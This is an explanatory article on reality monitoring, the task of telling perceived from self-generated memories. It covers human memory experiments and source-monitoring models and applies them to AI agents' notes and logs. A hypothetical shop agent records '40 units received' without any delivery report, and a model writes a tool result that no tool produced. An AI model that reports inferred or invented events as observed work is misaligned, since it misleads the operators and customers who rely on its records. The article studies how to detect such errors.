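# Reality-monitoring failures: mistaking one's own inferences and plans for observed events

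## Observed events, inferences and plans in one record

Reality monitoring is the ability to tell what one has perceived from what one has inferred, imagined or intended. The term comes from a 1981 paper by the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye. Johnson and Mitchell write in their encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* that the aim was to explain how people distinguish events that happened from events they only thought about, and why they sometimes confuse the two. A similar confusion can arise in the records of AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a long task and keeps notes on its progress. The agent infers or plans an event, and its notes later record it as having happened.

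In a hypothetical case, a shop uses an agent to manage its stock. On Monday the agent orders 40 desk lamps, and the supplier's system returns an order number and a delivery date of Thursday. The agent writes in its notes that it expects the lamps on Thursday and will then raise the number on sale in the web shop. On Thursday a new line in the notes reads "40 units received", but no delivery message has come from the supplier, the carrier or anyone in the shop.

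| Entry in the notes | Kind of statement | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| "Ordered 40 units on Monday" | Observed | The supplier's reply, with an order number |
| "Delivery expected Thursday" | Inferred | The date in that reply, and the assumption that the supplier will keep to it |
| "Restock the web shop on arrival" | Planned | The agent's own intention |
| "If only 30 come, order 10 more" | Hypothetical | A case the agent made up in order to prepare for it |
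| "40 units received" | Inferred, but worded as an observation | The order, the promised date, and the fact that it is now Thursday |

The first and last entries have the same grammar, so a reader who has only the notes cannot tell that one rests on an outside reply and the other on the agent's own reasoning. The inference is reasonable, but the word "received" claims an event that no outside source has reported. An entry such as "delivery due today, nothing heard yet" would be fine.

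"Received" would be an observation only if a message about the arrival reached the agent before it wrote the line and covered everything in the line. A stockroom scan that counted 40 lamps would be enough, as would a message from an employee who had counted them. A carrier's notice that a parcel had arrived would support only "parcel delivered", because the number 40 would still come from Monday's order. The same standard applies to the top row of the table. On Monday the agent observed the supplier's reply, and without that reply it could have recorded only that it had sent a request.

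### Reality monitoring and source monitoring

Reality monitoring means "discriminating memories of internally generated information from memories of externally derived information". This standard definition comes from a 1993 review by Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, which Arnould quotes in *reality monitoring*, an entry in the online thesaurus Loterre. Source monitoring is the wider task of judging any kind of origin, including which person, place or medium a memory came from. Loterre's *source monitoring* entry gives Mitchell's 2017 definition, "the mental activity of making attributions about the origin of subjective experiences".

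*Investigating the roles of medial prefrontal and superior temporal cortex* explains that researchers divide source monitoring further by the origins a person has to tell apart. Each kind has a counterpart in the shop. Remembering whether the delivery date came from the supplier or the carrier means choosing between two outside sources. Remembering whether the agent restocked the web shop or only planned to is output monitoring, which means remembering whether one has already carried out an intended action. Both possibilities there start with the agent itself. Reality monitoring is telling whether the lamps arrived or the agent only concluded that they must have, and it is the only one of the three that requires separating outside events from the agent's own thinking.

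Self-generated content includes inferences, mental images, hypothetical cases and plans. Plans concern real actions, but *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring* counts thinking through a plan among the memories that originate from the self, alongside dreams. Johnson and Mitchell give the everyday example of a person who cannot say whether they took their medication or just thought about taking it.

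Memories typically don't come with a record of their origin. People infer it from a memory's features, such as how much they can see and hear in it, and from their beliefs about what real and imagined events are like. These judgements are usually right. In the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Sorting Out What is Real* (2017), the neuroscientist Jon Simons says he daydreams during tedious paperwork but rarely mistakes the daydreams for reality. According to Johnson and Mitchell, however, the same mechanisms produce both right and wrong judgements, so people cannot rely on a mistaken memory feeling different from an accurate one.

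In an early experiment described in *Reality Monitoring*, Johnson and John Bransford had people listen to short stories, in one of which a spy throws a secret document into a fireplace just in time. Listeners were later likely to falsely recognise the sentence "the spy burned the secret document". Johnson stresses that this is more than a paraphrase, because the fire may not have been lit and the spy may have wanted to hide the paper. The listeners had inferred the likely outcome, as people do whenever they follow a story, and then mistook it for something they had heard. Someone who knows about an order and its delivery date may likewise infer that the delivery happened and mistake the inference for an observed event.

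This error differs from forgetting because the person remembers the content but mistakes its origin. Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, scored the two separately. They gave 45 adults familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy", some complete and some with the second word left for participants to supply. Participants later saw the first word again and judged whether its partner had been perceived, imagined or new. Calling a studied pair "new" was forgetting, while calling an imagined word "perceived" was an error about origin. Participants recognised the pairs they had completed themselves better than the pairs they had been given (89.8% against 82.8%, corrected for false alarms). People can therefore remember self-generated content very well, so a firm memory does not prove that something happened.

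Lying is also different, because a liar knows that no delivery came. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for ordinary users from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says that incorrect output is usually a side effect of missing, incorrect or low-quality context, meaning the text the model had to work from. It adds that users can easily feel the model is trying to deceive them. The explanation allows for exceptions, and Anthropic is describing its own product. The bare line "40 units received" would look the same if an agent had written it to make a task appear finished.

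If the stockroom scanner miscounts 38 lamps as 40 and the agent copies the figure, the entry is an ordinary factual mistake, but it honestly records an observation. Now suppose the lamps did arrive on Thursday morning and nobody told the agent. "40 units received" would be true, but it would still be a reality-monitoring failure, because the agent had no report of the arrival when it wrote the line. Checking such entries against the world will therefore miss the failures in which the agent guessed correctly.

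### The parts of an agent's record

A language model reads and produces text, so it needs other software to do something like place an order. This division of labour determines whether the model or the software writes each part of the record. Anthropic writes in *How tool use works*, its documentation for developers, "The model never runs anything on its own."

On Monday, the software surrounding the shop's model, called the harness, sends the model its instructions and a list of available tools. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request that specifies the ordering tool and its inputs (this lamp, 40 units). The harness carries out the request and passes the supplier's reply back to the model as a tool result. The model reads the result, then makes another call or finishes. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes essentially the same cycle for its coding agent Codex.

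An agent's software has to prevent the model from writing the results of its own tool calls. In a course on building agents, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows a model that should look up the weather in London with a tool. If the software lets the model keep going after it writes the request, the model makes up the answer, although no tool has run. The remedy is to stop the model just before the word "Observation:", run the tool, and insert the real output there. This is probably about the smallest reality-monitoring failure an agent can produce, in which text it generated itself takes the place reserved for an observation. Anthropic's interface puts tool results in a separate block, which software fills in, but the model can still describe a result that never came in its replies or notes.

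At any moment the model can use only the text in its context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* likens to a working memory. The windows of Anthropic's leading models hold up to a million tokens (fragments of words), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. People, software and the model all add text to the window, where the shop's instructions, the supplier's reply and the model's own earlier remarks appear one after another.

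The surrounding software writes the execution log, which is separate from the agent's notes. *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the log in Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents. It is an append-only list of every model call, tool call and result, meaning that the software adds new entries without changing old ones. With such a log, one can define a bad report without guessing at motives. If the agent's notes contain "asked the carrier" but the log contains no such call, the note is an overclaim, a report of work that the log shows the agent did not do.

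Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets Claude write notes for its own later use, in files that the developer's software stores after a session ends. Whenever a developer turns the tool on, the system adds an instruction to record "status / progress / thoughts etc in your memory". One file can therefore hold what happened, what remains to be done and what Claude was only considering.

When the model writes "40 units received" into its notes, the log gains a tool result confirming only that the software edited the memory file, not that any lamps arrived. When a later session opens the file, the software returns the model's own inference as a tool result, in the same kind of block that would have carried an outside delivery message.

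*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent records, grades the links between records by how each link came to exist. The running software may have emitted the link, a person or model may have inferred it afterwards, or the agent may have declared it. The survey rates the agent's own declarations as the weakest, because a source that an agent cites need not support the claim. The same caution applies to evidence links, which point from a recorded claim to the tool result or observation behind it, when the agent supplies them itself. The survey also separates what influenced an action from what justified it: "a false memory item can cause an action while supporting nothing". In the shop, the false "received" would trigger the restocking plan, and customers could buy lamps that nobody has seen.

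Compaction adds another layer of model-written text. When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, the software has the model summarise it and replaces the older text with the summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version in which developers can keep the most recent turns word for word. A summary of the lamp order might not preserve the difference between "expected" and "received".

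Some systems shorten the history by deleting parts of it. Anthropic describes a method that clears old tool results but keeps the record of each call. If the agent had queried the carrier on Wednesday and the answer was "in transit", the history on Thursday might show the query but not the reply. The model would have to query the carrier again or guess.

### When the original history survives

A person who doubts a memory cannot replay the original perception. They can reason about it, ask someone else who was there, or look for outside evidence, such as the train ticket in Garrison and colleagues' example. An agent may have far more access to its past. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Anthropic stores the session log outside the context window, where the agent can fetch any part of it, such as the few events before a particular moment. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's tool for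 testing models, similarly keeps the full message history. According to the tool's *Compaction* page, compaction changes only what the model sees.

The evidence may therefore still exist even when an entry in the notes is false. Anthropic's hosted service also logs changes to the notes, and according to *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, a developer can tell from that log which agent and session a memory came from. Someone who doubts "40 units received" could find the session that produced the line, read the events from Monday to Thursday word for word, and see an order and a supplier's reply but no delivery message.

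How far this works depends on what the operator keeps. Anthropic notes that messages removed by compaction can be recovered only if someone has stored them. OpenAI returns the result of its server-side compaction as an encrypted item, so a reviewer cannot read it directly to find where "expected" became "received". Wang and colleagues reviewed descriptions of logging systems and found none that reported protection against later tampering, so these logs are about as trustworthy as whoever holds them.

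Even in a complete and accurate log, the absence of an entry needs careful interpretation. If every delivery notice reaches the shop through one of the agent's tools, the missing message is good evidence that no notice came. But if employees sometimes take in parcels without telling the agent, the lamps may be in the stockroom anyway, and the log shows only that the agent had no grounds for writing "received".

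## Judging whether a memory came from perception or thought

Johnson and Raye's 1981 model sets out which features of a memory people use to infer where it came from. *Memory confusions for real and imagined completions of symmetrical visual patterns* (Finke, Johnson and Shyi, 1988) gives the example of remembering a film. Someone who saw the film would probably remember where and when they saw it, particular scenes and the relationships among the characters, while someone who only thought about seeing it would remember much less of this. A memory of a pure fantasy would usually contain more traces of the mental work that produced it, such as the effort of building up an image or reasoning towards a conclusion. Psychologists call these traces cognitive operations.

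These differences hold only on average, so some memories of imagined events will resemble memories of perceived ones. Johnson, Foley and Leach (1988), in *The consequences for memory of imagining in another person's voice*, predict from this that people should make more errors when the two kinds of memory contain about as much sensory detail, and also when the detail is of the same kind. For example, if a child's brother has a low voice and the child's imaginary playmate has a high one, the pitch of a remembered remark is a clue to its origin, even if the child remembers both voices equally clearly.

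In 1993 Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay extended the model to cover memories from any source. Garrison and colleagues list the features people can use in this wider model: the time and place of an event, sensory qualities such as colour or pitch, meaning and emotion, and cognitive operations. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that it came from the radio rather than television.

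People make a quick, fairly automatic judgement by either weighing such features together or comparing the memory with earlier ones of known origin. Sometimes they also reason more slowly, asking whether the event is plausible and fits what else they remember. *Predicting Accuracy in Eyewitness Testimonies With Memory Retrieval Effort and Confidence* gives the simple example of a person who judges a memory of a flying pig to be imagined because pigs can't fly.

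### How much one detail can tell

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 70% of perceived memories contain spatial detail, such as where in a room something stood, but only 30% of imagined memories do. Out of 100 perceived and 100 imagined memories, 70 perceived and 30 imagined ones would contain such detail. If a person finds it in a memory that was equally likely to be either, the chance that the memory came from perception rises from 50% to 70%. A quick judgement that the memory was perceived would still be wrong 30% of the time.

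Now suppose the person imagines things vividly, so that 60% of the imagined memories also contain spatial detail. Of the 130 memories with spatial detail, 70 come from perception, so a memory with that detail has a 54% chance of having been perceived. Spatial detail is now hardly a clue, even though the perceived memories are as rich as before. Its absence is also a weaker clue, because a memory without it now has a 43% chance of coming from perception, up from 30% in the first case.

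Other features can change the answer. Suppose 20% of perceived memories and 60% of imagined ones contain traces of effortful thinking, and that within each group these traces occur independently of spatial detail. If 70% of perceived memories and 30% of imagined ones have spatial detail, as before, then 14 of the 100 perceived memories and 18 of the 100 imagined ones would have both features. A memory with both would then be slightly more likely to be imagined.

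The starting odds also matter, and they depend on how plausible the event is. If only one in ten such memories came from perception, spatial detail would raise the chance that a given memory did from 10% to about 21%. The chance that someone really saw the flying pig starts so close to zero that no amount of spatial detail would make much difference. People presumably don't do these sums in their heads, but the sums show how much a feature should sway them.

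### Testing the model

The model works only if real and imagined memories differ. In 1988 Johnson and three colleagues had people rate their memories of real and imagined events from their own lives. Recent real events differed from imagined ones on every rating of context, but on only some of the ratings of perceptual detail. This hints that the setting of a memory is a better guide than its vividness. In *Cortical midline involvement in autobiographical memory*, however, people recalled real events more easily and more vividly than events they had previously imagined, and thought they recalled the real ones more accurately.

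People who recall an event as imagined already know that they imagined it, so their ideas of what such memories are like may influence these ratings. In a stronger test, researchers change what people imagine and then check whether those people can still tell it from what they perceived.

Johnson, Foley and Leach studied this with voices. Twenty-four students heard a lab assistant say some words and imagined others, 30 words in all. One group imagined saying the words themselves, another imagined them in a second assistant's voice, and a third imagined them in the voice of the assistant they were listening to. After about three minutes of chat, the students took a surprise test in which they said whether each word was heard, imagined or new. All three groups were about equally good at telling old words from new ones, at around 80% correct, but they differed in how well they could identify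 the origin of the words they recognised.

| Voice in which students imagined the words | Recognised words given the right origin | Imagined words reported as heard |
|---|---|---|
| Their own | 89% | 12% |
| A second assistant's | 78% | 17% |
| The speaker's | 62% | 44% |

The last two rows are the most useful to compare, because both groups imagined somebody else's voice and presumably produced about the same amount of sound detail. So the extra errors came from the resemblance between the imagined voice and the real one. In most of these errors, students called imagined words "heard". They called heard words "imagined" only 7% to 12% of the time, whichever voice they had imagined.

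The groups had only seven to nine members, but a second experiment found the same effect. Fifteen women heard the assistant's voice on tape and imagined some words in their own voice and others in the assistant's. They correctly identified the origin of 75% of the words they recognised when the imagined words had been in their own voice, compared with 64% when the imagined words had been in the assistant's.

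Johnson and colleagues take these results as evidence against a simpler theory, in which the mind tags each memory as internal or external and makes errors when it loses the tag. On that theory, the voice should make no difference, because the tag would be equally easy to lose in every group.

Garrison and colleagues' experiment with word pairs fits this explanation. When people had completed a pair in their heads, they were worse at remembering that they had done so if they had heard the first word than if they had read it. Inner speech resembles hearing more than reading. People also mistook imagined words for perceived ones more often than the reverse, whether they had heard or seen the pairs and whether they had answered aloud or silently. One possible reason is that people expect to remember making something up, so when they don't remember the effort, they conclude that the word came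 from outside.

In *Discriminating memories for actual and imagined taste experiences*, Kahan, Mohsen and colleagues (1999) asked blindfolded people to taste four common fruits and imagine tasting four others. Some concentrated on a few sensory qualities of each fruit and others on many. A week later, those who had concentrated on a few could accurately tell the tasted fruits from the imagined ones. Those who had concentrated on many still recognised the fruits they had tasted, but tended to believe that they had tasted the imagined ones too. This resembles the invented case in which vivid imagining raised the figure from 30% to 60%.

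The misleading detail can come from other things the person has perceived. In *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, Henkel and Franklin report three studies in which people were more likely to say they had seen an imagined object if it looked like one they had seen or was related to one in meaning. The more seen objects it resembled, the more errors they made. The misleading detail can also come from another sense. In *Cross-modal confusions between perceived and imagined events* (2000), people were more likely to falsely remember seeing an event when they had both heard it and imagined seeing it than when they had done only one of these. A person who hears a dog bark and pictures the dog might therefore be especially likely to remember having seen it.

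Cognitive operations are harder to study, because an image that takes more effort may also differ in other ways. Finke, Johnson and Shyi partly avoided this problem by using the same shapes in two orientations, 90 degrees apart. They showed 24 students halves of unfamiliar symmetrical shapes and asked them to imagine the missing half. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult), students rated the task 1.86 on average when the left and right sides mirrored each other and 2.50 when the top and bottom did.

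Another 96 students looked at a mixture of whole and half shapes. Half of them mentally completed the half shapes, while a control group only judged how complex they looked. All groups later recognised the shapes about equally well. But with the easy left-right shapes, students who had imagined the missing halves were worse than the control group at remembering which shapes they had seen whole. Imagining made no difference with the harder shapes.

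Finke and colleagues explain that an image built with little effort leaves little memory of having been built. They had not expected the students with the harder shapes to do as well as the control group, and suggest that memories of the effort made up for any confusion the images caused. They acknowledge that the easier images may just have been better ones. But an earlier study they describe found a similar pattern. People had more trouble distinguishing perceived events from real dreams than from dreams they had deliberately made up, presumably because the made-up dreams left more memory of the work involved.

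Finke and colleagues also liken completing a half-seen shape to inferring that the spy's document burned. In both cases a person perceives part of something and fills in the rest. They argue that such mixtures should be particularly easy to mistake for pure perception. Most everyday inferences are partly perceived and nearly effortless, and both properties make errors likely.

People can still find it considerably easier to identify the source of a memory when one possible source is themselves. Raye and Johnson (1980), in *Reality monitoring vs discriminating between external sources of memories*, studied pairs of students who took turns producing single words while others listened. Telling one's own words from a partner's was easier than telling apart the words of two other people.

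Judging where a memory came from also takes time. In two experiments, people saw or imagined pictures and later classified words as matching a seen picture, an imagined one or neither. They answered on a signal, which let the experimenters measure accuracy at different moments. People could tell old items from new ones before they could tell where the old ones came from, and they identified the origin of imagined items sooner than that of perceived ones. Someone who answers in a hurry may therefore know that an event is familiar without yet knowing whether it happened. Slowing down can help. In *Cross-modal confusions*, people made fewer errors when they considered the possible sources of a memory or examined its features more carefully.

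### Brain activity and imagery as it happens

Brain scans fit the idea that people use sensory detail as evidence of where a memory came from. In *Neural Processes Underlying Memory Attribution on a Reality monitoring Task* (2006), visual regions including the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, were more active for items that people judged they had been shown than for items they attributed to another source. King, Schubert and Miller (2015), in *Lateral posterior parietal activity during reality monitoring*, describe extra activity towards the back of the brain when people recognised items they had seen, but not when they recognised items they had imagined. There is weaker evidence that a particular region makes the judgement. Lavallé, Brunelin and colleagues (2023), in *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring*, pooled nine studies of 172 healthy people and found a cluster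 in the right anterior medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and others in the cerebellum and the connections of the thalamus. Few regions remained significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons, probably because there were few studies.

People can also confuse imagery with perception as they experience it. In 1910 the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while secretly projecting faint pictures of the same objects there. Nobody noticed the pictures. One explanation is that people discount anything that matches what they intend to imagine, even a real picture.

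Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, tested this idea online with 272 people. Participants looked at flickering noise and imagined a striped pattern tilted to the left or right. On the tenth and last trial, without warning, a faint real pattern appeared in the noise. When it matched what they were imagining, 41% said it was real, compared with 25% when it was tilted the other way, which is the opposite of what discounting predicts.

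The data fit a model in which imagery and perception add together. If V is the strength of the imagery, X the strength of the input from the eyes and α the weight of that input, a person experiences V + αX and calls it real when the total passes a threshold. Strong imagery alone could then pass the threshold. Dijkstra and Fleming tested this with another 339 people, who saw only noise. Forty of them reported a pattern, and they rated their imagery on that trial as more vivid than the others did (2.80 against 2.29 out of 5). The result may not extend far beyond faint patterns in noise. Dijkstra and Fleming also excluded 128 of the 400 participants they recruited for the main experiment, mostly because those participants could not see the patterns well enough.

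A later scanning experiment, *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, located such a combined signal in the fusiform gyrus. Fluctuations in the signal predicted on which trials people would confuse imagery with perception, and the signal interacted with a frontal network that encoded their judgments of what was real. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) argue in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* that to imagine whether a couch will fit through a door, a person needs everything that perception has taught them about how objects move. A separate system for imagination, though it might seem safer, would need a complete copy of that knowledge.

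Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea also conclude that no single sign always separates perception from imagination. Sensory detail doesn't, because some imagining needs fine detail. Deliberate control doesn't either, because images can come to mind unbidden and people also control their attention when they look at real things. The brain therefore has to weigh several cues, as in the 1981 model. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) found that confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality, at least with faint patterns, so feeling sure is no substitute for weighing these cues.

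### Judging other people's accounts

The same features appear in what people say and write, so others can use them to judge an account. *Verbal Lie Detection*, a review of research on spotting lies from speech, describes an early-1990s method for doing this. An assessor looks for sensory detail and details of place and time, which should be more common in accounts of real experience, and for signs of reasoning, which should be more common in invented ones. The review's example of such reasoning is "I must have had my coat on, as it was very cold that night".

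*Effects of the combination of P3-based GKT and reality monitoring* compared accounts from people in the roles of witness, guilty person and informed person. Witnesses gave more visual, spatial and temporal detail than the other two groups and showed fewer signs of reasoning. A person's role accounted for 73% of the variation in visual detail and 62% of the variation in signs of reasoning, but the groups did not differ in how much detail they gave about sounds.

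A large difference between groups in an experiment does not mean that a reader will usually be right about a single account. Without a scoring method, people do only slightly better than chance. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's 2006 review of deception experiments found an average accuracy of 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. In the invented example, someone who believed every memory with spatial detail and rejected every one without it would be right 70% of the time, but only 55% after vivid imagining.

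Research on lying also leaves out people who sincerely mistake an imagined event for a real one, the case that matters most for reality monitoring. It treats truths as memories of real events and lies as memories of imagined ones. A sincere mistake probably happens because the memory has the features of a memory of a real event, and the person's account is likely to have them too. Someone who only imagined tasting a fruit, but believes they really did, could describe its flavour at length.

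The problem is worse with written records, because a writer can add detail without remembering or observing anything. In the shop with the 40 lamps, the agent could as easily have written "40 boxed lamps arrived at 10:15 and are to the left of the stockroom door", since a language model can produce such a sentence from the order and its general knowledge of deliveries. If 70% of the true entries in a record and 70% of the false ones contain this kind of detail, finding it in an entry does not change the odds that the entry is true.

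Signs of reasoning are unreliable too, because they depend on the wording. "The lamps must have arrived, since they were due today" shows that the agent inferred the delivery, but shortening it to "lamps arrived" removes the only clue. The time and place in the longer note are useful mainly because someone can check them, for instance by looking for a stockroom scan at 10:15.

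## Measuring how often people and language models confuse the two

Researchers usually measure reality monitoring with a memory test. Participants first perceive some items and produce others themselves. After a delay, they get a cue for each item, mixed with cues for new items, and answer "perceived", "imagined" (or "self-generated") or "new". The researchers then compare each answer with the item's known origin.

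Garrison and colleagues ran their word-pair experiment this way, in eight rounds of 24 pairs each. After each pair, they instructed participants to say the whole pair, aloud in some rounds and silently in others. The test followed immediately, with 12 new first words mixed among the 24 old ones. Participants had four seconds for each answer. Other researchers wait longer between the experience and the test. Kahan and colleagues, for example, tested participants a week after the tasting.

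The results go into a confusion table, which sets the true origins against the answers.

| True origin | Answer "perceived" | Answer "imagined" | Answer "new" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived | Correct | Real item taken for an imagined one | Forgotten |
| Imagined | Imagined item taken for a real one | Correct | Forgotten |
| New | False recognition, credited to the outside world | False recognition, credited to oneself | Correct |

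The obvious measure of failure, how often people call imagined items "perceived", depends on how well they remember the items and how they guess, as well as on how well they can tell origins apart. Someone who has forgotten most of the items will answer "new" to most of them, and so make few errors of this kind. Someone who recognises an item but can't remember its origin has to guess, and a person who usually guesses "perceived" will make more of these errors than someone with an equally good memory who usually guesses "imagined".

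A common remedy is to take only the items a person recognised and count how many they assigned to the right origin. Garrison and colleagues scored accuracy this way. Cooper, Greve and Henson (2017) warn in *Assumptions behind scoring source versus item memory* that such scores still depend on how well people recognise items and how they guess. For instance, some "recognised" items are lucky guesses.

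### Separating memory from guessing

Batchelder and Riefer (1990), in *Multinomial Processing Models of Source Monitoring*, proposed a family of statistical models that estimate these influences separately. The models represent each answer as the end of a path through a tree, with probabilities at each fork. Bayen, Murnane and Erdfelder published a version in 1996 that *Adaptive memory* describes as one of the most widely used and best-validated models of its type in cognitive psychology.

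When someone is tested on an item they imagined, they detect that it is old with probability D. If they detect it, they also remember its origin with probability d and correctly answer "imagined". If they detect it but don't remember its origin, they guess "perceived" with probability g and "imagined" otherwise. If they don't detect the item, they guess that it is old with probability b and then guess its origin in the same way. Otherwise they answer "new". D measures item detection, d measures source discrimination, and b and g describe guessing.

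Two of these paths end in the error, so its probability is the sum of the two:

P("perceived" | imagined) = D(1 − d)g + (1 − D)bg

In tests of actions, the answer "performed" takes the place of "perceived", and the formula stays the same.

Suppose a person detects 70% of imagined items (D = 0.7), remembers the origin of 60% of those (d = 0.6), and guesses that 40% of the undetected items are old (b = 0.4). Out of 100 imagined items, they detect 70 and remember the origin of 42, leaving 28 whose origin they must guess. They also guess that 12 of the 30 undetected items are old, so they have to guess the origin of 40 items in total. If they guess "perceived" 30% of the time, they make 12 errors, and if they guess it 70% of the time, they make 28. The error rate more than doubles even though the person's memory hasn't changed.

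The opposite error, calling a perceived item imagined, becomes less common as g rises. Of 100 perceived items, the person again guesses the origin of 40, and wrongly calls 28 of them imagined when g is 0.3 and 12 when g is 0.7.

| True origin | g | "Perceived" | "Imagined" | "New" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived | 0.3 | 54% | 28% | 18% |
| Perceived | 0.7 | 70% | 12% | 18% |
| Imagined | 0.3 | 12% | 70% | 18% |
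| Imagined | 0.7 | 28% | 54% | 18% |
| New | 0.3 | 3.6% | 8.4% | 88% |
| New | 0.7 | 8.4% | 3.6% | 88% |

The rows for new items follow Bayen and colleagues' version, in which people can also detect that an item is new. The table assumes that they detect 70% of new items and guess "old" for 40% of the rest.

A researcher sees only the answers and has to work back to the probabilities. New items make this possible because they have no origin to remember, so any origin a person gives them is a guess. With g at 0.3, the person calls 12% of the new items old and says "perceived" for 3.6%, and dividing 3.6 by 12 recovers g. The person also misses 18% of the old items. Undetected items fall into either that 18% or the 12%, so they make up 30% of the total. D is therefore 0.7, and b is 12 divided by 30, or 0.4. The 12% error rate for imagined items means that the person guessed the origin of 40%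 of them (12 divided by 0.3). Subtracting the 12% that the person called old without detecting them leaves 28%. Since 70% were detected, the person lacked the origin for 40% of the detected items (28 divided by 70), and d is 0.6.

Real data are noisier, and people may detect one kind of item better than the other, so researchers apply the same logic using software that finds the values that best fit the whole table. In one condition of *Adaptive memory*, participants had judged words for their relevance either to survival or to moving abroad. They later attributed 7% of new words to the survival task and 8% to the moving task, which suggests little guessing bias. In *Trustworthy Tricksters*, which used the same kind of tree, g is the chance that a participant who has forgotten how a person behaved guesses that the person was a cheater.

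The example also shows that the usual scores can change while source discrimination stays the same. The person gives the right origin for 85% of the imagined items they recognise when g is 0.3, but for only 66% when g is 0.7. Averaging over perceived and imagined items gives 76% in both cases. But if item detection fell from 0.7 to 0.5, the average would drop to 71%, even with source discrimination unchanged.

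Garrison and colleagues' measure of error has a similar weakness. They counted "perceived" answers as a share of all wrong answers to imagined items, and "imagined" answers as a share of all wrong answers to perceived items. For the person in the example who usually guesses "perceived", the shares are 61% and 40%. Guessing alone would produce their finding that people mistook imagined words for perceived ones more often than the reverse. They allow for something like this, and cite earlier evidence that people tend to credit even new items to an outside source.

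A record that reports an imagined event as real is wrong whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. Telling people to be more careful about saying "perceived" may only lower g. In the example, this cuts that error from 28% to 12% but raises the opposite error, reporting a real event as imagined, by the same amount. Better source discrimination reduces both errors. With g at 0.5, raising d from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers the rate of each from 20% to 13%.

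### Choosing a tree

The accuracy of the estimates depends on the accuracy of the multinomial tree. Cooper and colleagues showed 18 younger and 18 older adults a series of objects on background scenes. Each scene appeared twice, and participants said whether it was new and, if not, whether the object had stayed in place or moved. On the standard scores, older adults were reliably worse both at recognising scenes and at remembering where the object had been. In the multinomial analysis, only memory for position differed reliably between the age groups. When guessing, people in all groups chose "stay" about three times in four.

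The contrast was reversed for three patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. Standard scores showed no reliable difference between the patients and the older adults, but the multinomial analysis showed that the patients were worse at both tasks. The multinomial result is closer to what doctors would expect from such damage, although three patients is a very small sample.

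Cooper and colleagues also built a different tree. The usual tree assumes that people first detect an item and then may remember its origin. The new one assumes that they first try to recall the whole episode, including its origin, and rely on a feeling of familiarity if that fails. In the example, this tree would give a 0.42 chance of recalling the episode (0.7 × 0.6) and, if recall fails, a 0.48 chance of familiarity (0.28 ÷ 0.58). Both trees predict the same answers, but "item memory" is 0.70 in the usual tree and 0.48 in the new one, so anyone comparing scores from two papers should check that both used the same tree. In a second experiment, where confidence ratings gave more data, the new tree fitted better.

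Another objection is that the forks are all-or-nothing. A person either detects an item or doesn't, whereas memories seem to vary smoothly in strength. Signal-detection theory allows for this variation and assumes that people's answers depend on whether a memory's strength passes a cut-off. The psychologist Kinchla criticised the all-or-nothing, or threshold, assumption, and Batchelder and Riefer replied in *Measuring Memory Factors in Source Monitoring*, defending their model as a good approximation. *Signal Detection and Threshold Models of Source Memory* reports five experiments that deliberately changed people's response bias. Both kinds of model captured the bias in the parameters meant for it, so the choice between them probably matters less than using one of them.

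### Language models and their own words

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave a version of the word-pair test to six open-weight models: four versions of Google's Gemma 3, and Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. These models date from 2024 and 2025 and are far less capable than the leading models of late 2026, so the error rates may not carry over to newer models.

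For each pair, the model received a first word with either a second word or a blank. It copied the second word if there was one and filled in the blank with its own word if there wasn't. It also rated how closely the two words were related. Then it judged whether the second word was "external" (given to it) or "internal" (its own) and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

When asked immediately, every model identified its own words every time. Ranjan and colleagues explain that the word was still in the context window, so the model could look it up. Accuracy on supplied words ranged from 48% for the smallest Gemma to 100% for several other models. The best predictor of a wrong judgement was a copying error, in which the model wrote a different word from the one it had received. The smallest Gemma did this with 63% of the supplied words when it had to do every task in one reply. After a copying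 error, it is unclear whether the word should count as supplied or as the model's own, because the model had made up the word it reported.

In the delayed version, models worked through all 10 or 20 pairs before the test. They then saw only the first word of each pair and had to say where the second had come from. Without feedback, they correctly identified the source of 76% of the supplied words but only 38% of the words they had produced themselves.

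The gap between the models' accuracy on supplied words (0.763) and on their own words (0.385) could come entirely from a tendency to answer "external". Ranjan and colleagues lean towards a different explanation, that the models remembered supplied words much better. They say that Johnson and Raye's theory predicts this, because memories from outside should have richer features. But the gap can also be explained with the multinomial model. This test had no new items, so D and b drop out, and the chance of being right is d + (1 − d)g for supplied words and d + (1 − d)(1 − g) for the language model's own. The two add up to 1 + d, so the accuracies give a d of about 0.15 and a g of about 0.72. This calculation is rough, because it pools six different models and assumes that they can identify both kinds of word equally well.

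The paper's own signal-detection analysis supports the same conclusion. It measures discrimination with d′ ("d prime"), which is zero for someone who cannot tell the sources apart. Without feedback, most of the models had a d′ close to zero. One version of Gemma misjudged all of its own words in 376 of 400 conversations. Llama 3.3 was the exception, with a d′ of 2.0 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20. A d′ of 2.0 corresponds to about 84% correct for someone without a guessing bias.

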